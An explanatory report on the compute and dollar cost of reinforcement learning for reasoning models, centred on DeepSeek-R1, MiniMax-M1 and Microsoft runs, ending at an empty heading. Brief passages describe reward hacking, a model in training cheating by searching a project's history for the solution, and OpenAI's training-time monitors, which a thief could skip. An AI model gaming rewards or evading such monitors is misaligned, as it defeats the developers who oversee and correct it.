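# The compute cost of reinforcement learning for reasoning on an existing pretrained model

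## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model, and why its cost matters

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers (trillions in the largest models) that training adjusts. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers usually build such a model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model practises predicting the next token on a very large body of text. This is usually 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, which opens a course on training language models. A run of that size occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

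Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a version with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

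Post-training covers all training after pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, distinguishes three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. Preference training moves it towards answers that people or other models favour in comparisons. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, get much of their ability from this method. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) were the first prominent reasoning models.

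### The reinforcement learning loop

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its procedure in some detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model made by applying RL directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first.

In each training step, DeepSeek's model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, 512 in all. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 late in training). A complete attempt, including all its working, is called a rollout. If the model can use tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, the rollout also includes every tool call. A program scored each rollout on whether its final answer was correct and whether its layout followed the required format, counting the two equally. DeepSeek then updated the model's weights. To save time, the company generated rollouts in rounds of 8,192, enough for 16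 updates.

The size and direction of an update depend on how a rollout compares with the other attempts at the same question. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives rollout *i* an advantage of

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is its score, and the mean and standard deviation run over the 16 scores in the group. Suppose, leaving layout aside, that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers it for the others. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by shifting a rollout's probability, and it penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

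Under this formula, a question contributes nothing if all 16 attempts fail or all succeed, because every score then equals the mean. RL of this kind therefore needs a model that already solves a task now and then, and that ability is much of what makes a set of weights valuable to a new owner. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RL as turning behaviour that works sparingly in the base model into robust behaviour, and adds that RL for reasoning seems to have become viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards. Guo and colleagues similarly report that their base model's pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which let it produce plausible candidate solutions for RL to select from.

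The gains can be large. In 10,400 steps of RL, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer as it checked and revised its own working. But RL on problems with right answers does not by itself produce a good general assistant. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and it scored only 46.6% on a test of following instructions. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 83.3% on that test after DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning and further rounds of RL, some of them with preference scores.

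### Why mathematics and code came first

A run of 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each requires more than five million scores. People cannot score that many rollouts, and a program can do so only where it has something definite to check. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. The model puts its final answer in a box, a few lines of code extract it, and the reward is 1 if the answer is 77. For programming, the checker runs the model's code on inputs with known outputs, so it can accept any correct program. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), automatic checking is one reason why RL became central to reasoning models. Consistent with this, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reported in 2025 that o1's greatest gains over GPT-4o, the model OpenAI started from, came in verifiable domains.

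An explanation of an economic concept has no such test. To score it automatically, developers train a second model, called a reward model, on people's comparisons between answers. The first model can then learn to get higher scores without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. Guo and colleagues therefore did not use reward models for reasoning tasks, and in the last RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 they used preference scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

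Not every mathematical or programming task suited RL either. DeepSeek left out proofs because it was hard to check whether they were correct, and kept problems whose answer is a number, an expression or an equation. Software engineering tasks can be checked with tests, but these took so long to run that DeepSeek did not apply large-scale RL to software engineering. Whether a task suits RL therefore depends partly on how long its results take to check. Developers now use the term "RL environment" for a set of tasks together with the software they run in and the means of scoring the results. According to Lambert, many environments relied on other language models as graders by late 2026.

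### Units and comparisons

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Bills and budgets more often use GPU-hours, each of which is one AI chip in use for one hour. A figure in GPU-hours is hard to interpret without the chip type. The H100 is an Nvidia chip common in Western data centres, and the H800 is a variant that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Epoch assumes that training runs at 30% of that speed, though this is uncertain for RL. At that rate, an H100-hour yields roughly 10^18 FLOP. Epoch takes $2 as a typical cloud price for a GPU-hour.

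Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek-R1 was built on, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, so it is about an eighteenth of what the total would suggest. All 671 billion must still fit in memory, so even a modest run needs many chips at once.

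The cost also depends on what is counted. The final run is the training run that produced the released model. R&D compute covers all of a developer's research and training, including experiments and failed runs. In three cases that Epoch AI examined (OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax), final runs made up a small share of R&D compute spending. Comparing one developer's final RL run with another's whole research budget would therefore make RL look far cheaper than it is.

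### Who might hold the weights

A weight holder is anyone who has a copy of a model's weights and can train it further. Some hold an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has put online for anyone to download without permission. Others have a licence, and some may have stolen their copy. Three cases need separate treatment because the holders' resources differ.

A small research group at a university or non-profit starts from open weights and can typically rent tens or hundreds of chips for some weeks. Money is its main constraint, and it can seldom afford to repeat a large run that fails. A well-funded company may start from the same open weights, but it has engineers, a budget in the millions or more, and often a stream of customer data for building tasks.

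The state-backed thief has taken the weights of a closed model, through an intrusion or an insider. A government can use far more computing power than a university can, and the stolen model may be stronger than any open one. The model may also have gone through extensive RL already, so the thief would benefit from that spending too. But a thief with only the weights lacks the developer's training code, tasks and scoring software, and cannot ask the developer for help.

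Stealing a model's weights is different from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A distiller still needs a model of their own to train, while someone who steals the weights has the model itself. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI said that China-based AI companies were using distillation against American frontier models, as Townsend reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). The agencies' warning is not evidence that anyone has stolen weights.

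### What "cheap" can mean

The cost of RL matters because it affects whether someone who holds a model's weights can keep improving the model without pretraining a new one. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as tool use and better prompting. Most of these techniques improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They concluded that such improvements might be hard to govern, since a wide range of actors could make them. Their work reviewed existing results and ran no experiments, and it predates the large-scale RL used for reasoning models.

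SemiAnalysis later reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and that for 18 months the company's gains came only from post-training and more RL. If the report is right, a developer can improve its models substantially without new pretraining. But developers with fewer resources might not be able to do the same, since OpenAI had one of the largest compute budgets in the industry. In November 2026, Lambert said he thought complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly becoming less accessible, much as pretraining had seemed to be at the start of 2023.

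If pretraining costs P and RL costs f times as much, training from scratch costs P(1 + f), while someone who already has the pretrained weights pays only fP. Having the weights therefore saves 1/(1 + f) of the total cost. That is 99% when f is 0.01, half when RL costs as much as pretraining, and a fifth when RL costs four times as much. DeepSeek-R1's RL cost a small fraction of its base model's pretraining, but the leading laboratories now reportedly spend more on RL than on pretraining.

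If RL on fixed weights continues to need little compute, others can keep improving a published or stolen model for years, and nobody can recall it. They can also undo its safeguards; Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further fine-tuning could compromise the protections of a public model. If RL comes to need as much compute as pretraining, whoever holds the model still gets a head start, but improving it takes compute of the same order as the pretraining they avoided.

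RL can be "cheap" in at least three senses, and being cheap in one does not always mean being cheap in the others. It can be cheap relative to pretraining the same base model, which is the ratio f above. It can be cheap relative to the holder's budget, in dollars and available chips. Or it can be cheap relative to what the leading laboratories spend at the same time, which affects whether the holder can keep pace with them or only improve on the model it started with.

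In a hypothetical case, pretraining cost $100 million and a useful RL run costs $5 million, or 5% as much. A well-funded company can pay for the run, but a university group with $200,000 cannot. If the leading laboratories each spend $1 billion on RL that year, the company will probably still fall behind them unless its methods are much more efficient. If a small model instead cost $100,000 to pretrain and needs another $100,000 of RL, the RL costs as much as pretraining, but the university group can afford it.

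Several kinds of evidence bear on these comparisons. The compute cost of a run can be estimated from the model's size and the number and length of rollouts, though the result depends on assumptions about efficiency. Developers have published budgets for their own models, usually for final runs only. Outsiders have trained reasoning models from public weights, mostly small ones, and a few companies have done much larger runs on open-weight models. Scaling experiments measure how performance changes as RL compute grows, which cost figures alone don't show. The leading laboratories publish little, so the evidence about them is mainly press reports and outside estimates.

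## How the cost of a reinforcement learning run adds up

An estimate of the compute in an RL run starts with a count of tokens. The number of rollouts times their average length gives the total, and the rest is multiplication:

FLOP ≈ 6 × rollouts × tokens per rollout × active parameters

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training uses per active parameter on each token. The forward pass multiplies the network's inputs by its weights and adds up the products, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. The backward pass calculates how a small change to each weight would have changed the result, which takes about 4. Pretraining uses the same two passes, so the rule gives the compute for both phases in the same unit. The rule is rough and leaves out some of the extra work of relating each token to a long stretch of earlier text.

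### A small run and a large one

Epoch AI applied the rule to Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters that Microsoft built. Its RL stage lasted 90 steps, and in each step the model made 8 attempts at each of 64 problems. With an assumed 10,000 tokens per rollout, the sum is

90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens

6 × 14 billion × 460 million ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP

At roughly 10^18 FLOP per H100-hour, that is under 40 H100-hours, or about $70. Epoch estimates that this is less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute. The least certain input is the average rollout length, which Epoch read off the middle of a graph, but tripling it would only raise the cost to the low hundreds of dollars. These figures cover only the RL stage. Microsoft had first fine-tuned the model on reasoning examples that came partly from OpenAI's o3-mini, so some of the model's skill came from compute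 that OpenAI had already paid for.

A larger run, with invented round numbers, might use a model with 32 billion active parameters, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V3 has, to make one million rollouts of one million tokens each. The rollouts total 10^12 tokens, and the run takes about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30% of peak speed, that is nearly 180,000 H100-hours, which cost about $360,000 at $2 an hour. The compute is about 6% of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch gives for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

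If the developer keeps the same model and training method but makes ten times as many rollouts, each ten times as long, the compute and its price both rise a hundredfold, to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and about $36 million. That is more than six times DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. For a model that took as much compute to pretrain as DeepSeek-V3, already having the weights would save 94% of the total compute with the smaller run and about 14% with the larger one.

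### Why generating tokens takes most of the chips

The model must generate each rollout before it can learn from it, which takes a separate forward pass at about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. This raises the 6 in the rule to 8, and the total for the hypothetical one-million-rollout run to about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. By FLOP count alone, generation would need a quarter of the chips.

Developers in 2026 used far more compute for reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model with about 35 billion active parameters out of roughly a trillion. The company's largest RL job ran on 4,864 Nvidia GB300 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100. Of these, 4,096 generated rollouts and 768 updated the weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar split, with up to 8,576 GPUs for generation and up to 1,920 for training, across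 twelve jobs that together ran more than 80 million rollouts.

If each of Microsoft's two groups of chips had processed the same tokens once, a training chip would have done about 16 times as much arithmetic as a generating chip. The real gap was smaller, because the generating chips also reread text and produced rollouts that never reached training. But much of the gap arises because a chip has to generate each rollout one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before. It fetches the weights from memory for every new token and does little arithmetic with them each time. A training chip can process all of a rollout's tokens together because the whole rollout already exists.

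Operators make up for this by generating many rollouts side by side, so that one fetch serves all of them. Memory limits how many can run at once, because the chip stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in each rollout, known as the KV cache, and this store grows with the length of the text. Microsoft AI found that it was the main bottleneck on single-turn problems, where an output could reach 128,000 tokens. Part of the solution was the model's architecture, which the company had fixed before pretraining. Five of every six attention layers (the parts that relate a token to earlier ones) look back only 512 tokens. Anyone starting from an existing pretrained model inherits its architecture, so some open models will cost more to run RL on than others of the same size.

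Rollouts also finish at different times. In synchronous RL, the simplest arrangement, every rollout in a batch must finish before the weights change, so one slow rollout can hold up all the chips. According to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source RL libraries, a batch of 32,000-token rollouts on a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours, while the GPUs meant for training sit idle. In *Laminar* (2025), Sheng, Tong and colleagues also traced severe GPU underuse to a minority of very long rollouts.

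One remedy is to start more rollouts than a step needs, stop generating once enough have finished, and complete the others in later steps. *APRIL* (2025) reports that this raised the generation rate by up to 44%. *Iris* (2026), which describes training a web search agent, uses a related method that starts about twice as many rollouts as a step needs.

The other remedy is to put generation and training on separate groups of chips so that neither waits for the other. Hugging Face found that the libraries had converged on this approach, which also makes it possible to spread some of the work over distant sites. The generating chips then work with slightly outdated weights. Microsoft AI sent them new weights after every 5 updates and threw away any rollout more than 40 updates behind.

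Other rollouts are wasted because the problem is too easy or too hard for the model to learn from. To limit this, Microsoft AI first generated 16 rollouts per problem and continued only if between 5% and 80% of them succeeded. It then generated 128 more and dropped the problem if fewer than 10% or more than 80% of those succeeded. The first check let it drop most unsuitable problems after 16 rollouts instead of 144. Even so, the number of tokens used for training will understate the number generated, sometimes by a lot.

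The number format also affects the cost. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and some developers generate rollouts in 8-bit. Microsoft AI kept both generation and training at 16 bits because small differences between the two made training unstable.

The $0.36 million for the hypothetical run covers only the forward and backward passes of training. If generation occupied 5.3 chips for every training chip, as in Microsoft's largest job, the total would be about 1.1 million H100-hours, or $2.3 million. That is probably near the high end, since the company describes a ratio of 5 to 1 as the most a job needs. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) provides a low-end measurement from a small synchronous run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 Huawei Ascend chips. Generation took 49% of the time in each step, and 58%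 when the experimenters lengthened the outputs to imitate extended reasoning. If generation took about half the time in the hypothetical run, the training cost would double to about $0.7 million.

The 30% utilisation assumed in these estimates may also be too high. Microsoft AI reached about 20% of peak in pretraining after more than twenty optimisations, and pretraining keeps chips busy more easily than RL does. However, its chips were faster and harder to use fully. At 20%, the range becomes roughly $1 million to $3.4 million, and the run with a hundred times the tokens would cost $100 million or more.

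### Longer tasks

The length of a rollout depends mostly on the task. In his November 2026 lecture, Lambert showed a Microsoft chart of one million rollouts from a single day of a production run, which gives the following typical durations:

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
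| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A turn is one call to the model, which may then use a tool and read the result. The durations include time spent waiting for tools, so they don't measure compute. Lambert thought that tasks lasting an hour or so probably took millions of tokens each, which would make the one million tokens in the hypothetical run modest for this kind of work. He also pointed out that Microsoft was not at the frontier, where some tasks last for days.

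In a task with many turns, the model also processes far more tokens than it generates, because the prompt for each turn contains the transcript so far. If a transcript grows evenly to a final length of L tokens over 249 turns, the prompts add up to about 125 × L. Processing them all from scratch would take about 250 FLOP per active parameter for each token of the final transcript, about forty times the 6 in the rule. To avoid this, operators keep the KV cache from one turn to the next and process only the new text. Microsoft AI reports that 97–98% of prompt tokens in its production runs came from the cache. With 249 turns, the remaining 2–3% would still be about three times the length of the transcript, and processing it would take as much arithmetic as the whole training pass. A weight holder with less capable serving software could therefore need several times as much compute for the same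 rollouts.

Rollouts have grown longer because developers have moved to harder tasks and because RL itself tends to lengthen a model's attempts. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, illustrates the effect of harder tasks with an example from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined, and o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. By the essay's guess, about one million of those tokens were output. A laboratory training at the edge of such a model's ability would need rollouts of that length.

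The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000, according to the same essay. Microsoft AI limited its rollouts to 8,000 tokens at first and doubled the limit in stages to 128,000, because a weak model rarely benefits from long reasoning. The later steps of such a run can use many times as much compute as the early ones.

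*T1* (2026), on training a model to work in a computer terminal, reports that the starting model averaged 41 turns per task on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the model after RL averaged 94. The trained model also solved 33% of the hard tasks, up from 20%, so the extra turns were not simply waste. But a compute budget based on the starting model's turn count would have been too low for the run.

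Long tasks need ordinary computers as well as AI chips. By 2026 developers were running very large numbers of software engineering tasks at once, each in its own sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can edit files and run programs. SemiAnalysis notes that the number of sandboxes rises with the number of rollouts in progress, and that the delay in starting a sandbox is a major overhead. At one million rollouts a day, about 65,000 would be in progress at any moment if each took 93 minutes. For mathematics problems that take 7 minutes each, the number would be fewer than 5,000, and most of those need no sandbox.

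The sandboxes mainly need CPUs and memory. In *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), where a model learns to operate desktop software, a single attempt could last more than 40 minutes, and the developers managed the desktop machines as a separate pool from the GPUs. A FLOP count includes neither the cost of running these machines nor the cost of making the environments.

### Graders and monitors

A program that compares a number with the right answer takes almost no compute. A language model used as a grader has to process the rollout, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. If the grader is as large as the model in training, one pass over the whole rollout adds a third to the 6 in the rule, and three passes would double it. Caching does not help much, because the grader is usually a different model and has to process the text from the start.

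Developers often want a model to read the same answer several times. For instruction following, Microsoft AI had a model judge each requirement separately and averaged several judgements. Its reward model for general helpfulness compares a set of answers to the same question. The order of the answers affected the scores, so the company ran the reward model once for each answer, rotating the order each time. With four answers, the reward model reads each one four times. The company also used language models to look for cheating in software tasks, such as when the model being trained searches the project's history for the finished solution.

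The compute needed for grading depends on how much of each rollout the grader processes. Grading probably took little compute in Microsoft AI's helpfulness training, because those answers are short. When the company combined its specialist models, helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the training examples but only 2% of the tokens. The grader in *Iris* also processes very little text per rollout, since it checks only the agent's final answer against a reference. But it has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and the training cluster held several copies. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of each copy alone fill the memory of at least five H100s. A small research group could need more hardware for a grader this large than for the model it is training.

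Some developers also monitor the model while it trains. OpenAI extended its monitoring after a security incident in July 2026 involving its models and Hugging Face. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. OpenAI requires this for all RL with tools on models at or above the level of Sol, one of its 2026 models. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. If generation takes 84% of the chips, as in Microsoft AI's largest job, a 20% overhead on generation increases the size of the whole job by about 17%.

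Unlike the other additions, monitoring can be left out without stopping a run. A thief could skip it, and so could a company training a weaker model on harmless tasks. Graders are harder to drop because without them the model's holder could train only on tasks that a program can check. Even so, a 20% change is small compared with the hundredfold difference that the number and length of rollouts can make.

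### What the same compute can buy

The formula is most reliable for estimating proportional changes in compute. Halving either the rollout length or the number of active parameters halves the FLOP. The formula does not predict how much the model improves. By its estimate, one million rollouts of one million tokens use the same FLOP as 100 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens, but the second run produces a hundred times as many scores to learn from.

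The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay compares how much information a model gets from RL and from pretraining. When the only result is success or failure, a rollout can give the model at most one bit, and only if it succeeds half the time. For a rollout of one million tokens, that is at most a millionth of a bit per token, compared with perhaps three bits per token for most of a pretraining run. The essay concludes that RL on the longest tasks offers something like a millionth as much information per FLOP. By this measure, the hypothetical run would give the model at most a million bits, or about 125 kilobytes, for $0.36 million or more.

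The essay treats these figures as upper limits on what a model could learn, not as a measure of value. Giving partial credit would raise the limit for RL. Whether an attempt succeeded is also usually more relevant to a task than the next word of a random web page. The author guesses that RL produces deep ability in the areas a laboratory trains on, with less spillover to other areas than pretraining gave.

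Short rollouts may also prepare a model poorly for long tasks, even if the same money buys more of them. A model that works for only 10,000 tokens at a time in training may never have to recover from a mistake it made an hour earlier. Developers have to train the same starting weights at several budgets and test the results to find out what a larger RL budget adds.

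## What DeepSeek and other developers report spending on their own models

DeepSeek has published GPU-hours for both the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 and the RL that led to DeepSeek-R1. Both ran on H800s, so the figures can be compared without converting between FLOP and hours or between chip types.

### The pretraining bill for DeepSeek-V3

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in a little under two months, using 2.664 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. It then used 119,000 GPU-hours to train the model on longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. The total was 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

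DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU hours, less than 0.2% as much compute as pretraining. V3 was not a reasoning model, though DeepSeek distilled some reasoning ability into it from a model in the R1 series. The 5,000 hours very probably exclude the training of that R1-series model, since DeepSeek later reported using far more compute for R1-Zero.

Epoch AI found the V3 figures plausible, and if anything high for a model of this design, though many people doubted them when they came out. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the pretraining run would have taken about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at roughly 23% of their peak 8-bit speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to estimate about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model of V3's size, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its dollar estimate was only about half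 of DeepSeek's because it assumed cheaper compute. Anyone can confirm the model's size from the published weights, but the figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens comes only from DeepSeek.

### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to V3's base model, then used R1-Zero to help make the training data for R1, which it released as its main product.

R1-Zero first made several attempts at each of a few thousand questions, and DeepSeek kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on these examples to get an intermediate model called Dev1. It then trained Dev1 with RL to get Dev2, using the same number of rollouts per step as in R1-Zero's training and an extra reward for keeping its reasoning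 in one language.

Dev2 then answered a much larger set of questions, generating about 600,000 correct solutions. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. It fine-tuned V3's base model, rather than Dev2, on these 800,000 examples to produce Dev3. A final RL stage of 1,700 steps, on reasoning tasks and general requests, produced R1.

The scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1*. AIME is the school mathematics competition on which R1-Zero made large gains. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

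| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning of the base model on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | RL on Dev1 | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning of the base model on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | RL on Dev3 | 79.8% | 87.6% |

Dev3 matched R1-Zero in mathematics without any RL of its own. Its training examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, and DeepSeek trained on the full set two or three times. At the speed of V3's pretraining, that would take roughly 1,600 to 2,300 H800-hours and cost less than $5,000. The cost was this low only because DeepSeek had already paid for the RL that produced the examples. Epoch AI suggests this is why companies such as OpenAI might want to keep their models' reasoning secret.

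### The $294,000

The first version of DeepSeek's report on R1, in January 2025, gave no training cost. A later version, which also appeared in the journal Nature, has a table of costs at $2 per H800-hour:

| Item | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

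The figures agree with the running times that DeepSeek gives. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, which is 101,376 GPU-hours, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same number, which is 40,960. With the 5,000 hours for data, the sum is a little over 147,000. (DeepSeek also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days". Four full days would add 8,000 GPU-hours, or $16,000.)

The 80-hour run accounts for $82,000 of the $294,000 total, and more than two-thirds of the total went on R1-Zero. Many news reports gave the full $294,000 as the price of the 80-hour run, which cannot be right because it would mean that an H800 cost more than $7 an hour.

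The 147,000 hours are 5.5% of the hours spent pretraining V3, or 5.3% of the total including V3's context extension and post-training. Someone who already had V3's base model and could repeat DeepSeek's work at the same price would therefore avoid about 95% of the combined cost.

### Why the outside estimate was too high

Before DeepSeek published these numbers, Epoch AI estimated that the RL for R1-Zero took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If RL ran as efficiently as pretraining, that would cost about $1 million, or a fifth of the cost of V3's pretraining. Epoch thought the later stages might double the cost, but it was unsure of its other inputs and kept $1 million as its estimate for all the stages together. DeepSeek's reported total was less than a third of that estimate, and its reported cost for R1-Zero alone was about a fifth of the estimate.

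The largest error in Epoch's estimate was the number of rollouts. Epoch assumed 8,000 steps of 65,536 rollouts each, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and named the batch size as its biggest source of uncertainty. DeepSeek used 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts, or 5.3 million rollouts in total, about a hundredth of the 524 million that Epoch assumed. With Epoch's other inputs unchanged (an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout and 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, including generation), the estimate falls to about 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

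The dollar estimate was much closer than the FLOP estimate because Epoch made a second error in the opposite direction. It assumed that RL would use the chips as efficiently as pretraining had, at about 23% of their peak speed. If 101,000 H800-hours produced 6 × 10^21 FLOP, the chips ran at about 1% of peak. The real figure may be somewhat higher because rollouts grew longer late in training, but doubling their average length would still give only about 2%. Epoch had considered a rate of 5% of peak, which would have made RL as expensive as pretraining, but thought it unrealistic.

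Long rollouts probably account for much of the low utilisation. DeepSeek generated rollouts in rounds of 8,192, or 16 per chip, and moved the model out of the chips' memory at the end of each phase to make room for the next. The run's 650 rounds took 198 hours, an average of 18 minutes each. At 50 tokens a second, Epoch's figure for how fast DeepSeek served R1 to customers, a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. If at least one rollout in every round reached the token limit then in force, generation alone would have taken about 143 of the 198 hours. DeepSeek made the longest rollouts finish sooner by having the model predict several tokens ahead and then check its predictions.

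R1-Zero's RL used about 0.2% as many FLOP as V3's pretraining, but nearly 4% as many GPU-hours. GPU-hours better reflect what DeepSeek paid, but someone with the weights and software that keeps the chips busier might produce the same rollouts for much less money, or many more rollouts for the same money. To estimate the cost accurately, outsiders need to know both the amount of computation and the efficiency, and developers often publish neither.

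### What the $294,000 leaves out

DeepSeek first tested its methods on a smaller model of about 30 billion parameters, using Nvidia A100 chips. It does not give the cost of those experiments, and the table has no entry for failed or repeated runs. V3's budget also leaves out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The omitted costs could be large, since experiments take up much of the R&D compute at the companies whose spending is known.

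Other omitted work used less compute but took a lot of labour. DeepSeek needed about 80,000 automatically checkable questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic for RL. It also had to create test cases for more than 7,600 competition programming problems, because the originals were not public, and filter out bad ones using correct and incorrect human submissions. The reward model for helpfulness needed 66,000 pairs of answers, and V3 judged each candidate pair four times. The table has no separate line for this work or for the fine-tuning runs, and it includes no wages.

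The hourly price of $2 is also an assumption, based on the cost of renting similar chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so it may have paid a different amount. Some of V3's ability may also have come from other companies' spending, because DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pretraining text contained many answers written by OpenAI models.

These omissions make $294,000 far too low as an estimate of what it cost to invent the method. The figure is more useful as a guide to costs for someone who already has the model's weights and follows the published recipe, because they don't have to pay for DeepSeek's research again. They would still have to write the training software and collect the questions, as outsiders who tried to reproduce R1 had to do.

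### MiniMax-M1

In June 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax published the cost of RL training for a reasoning model of similar size, with 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the full RL run took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $534,700 in rental fees. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours at roughly $2.07 an hour, so the reported figures are at least consistent with each other. The run used about 1.8 times as many GPU-hours as all of the R1 work in DeepSeek's table.

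But before starting RL, MiniMax continued pretraining its existing base model, MiniMax-Text-01, on another 7.5 trillion tokens, half as many as DeepSeek used for all of V3. Mathematics, science, code, books and reasoning made up 70% of this text, to strengthen the model's reasoning. MiniMax gives no cost for this stage. At DeepSeek's efficiency, adjusted for the larger number of active parameters, it would have taken about 1.7 million H800-hours, or $3.3 million, which is six times the RL cost that MiniMax advertised.

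If RL works well only after this kind of extra pretraining, the cost of RL alone understates the total cost for someone who already has a model's weights. MiniMax's report does not show what the same RL would have achieved without the extra pretraining, so it is unclear whether that stage was necessary. R1-Zero did not need it, but its base model, V3, had already been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code. Anyone who starts from a recent base model with similar pretraining may also be able to skip it.

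MiniMax also had to solve problems that are not reflected in its reported cost. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used, at first failed to produce long reasoning in MiniMax's model. MiniMax traced this to GRPO's limit on how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability. The limit tended to exclude from the update rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which a model often uses when it begins to reconsider its approach. MiniMax's replacement, CISPO, instead caps the weight given to each token, so that every token still contributes to the update. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO needed half as many training steps as a rival method, DAPO, to reach the same mathematics score. MiniMax's first RL attempts also stalled because the software for generating rollouts and the software for training calculated at different precisions.

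### DeepSeek's later models

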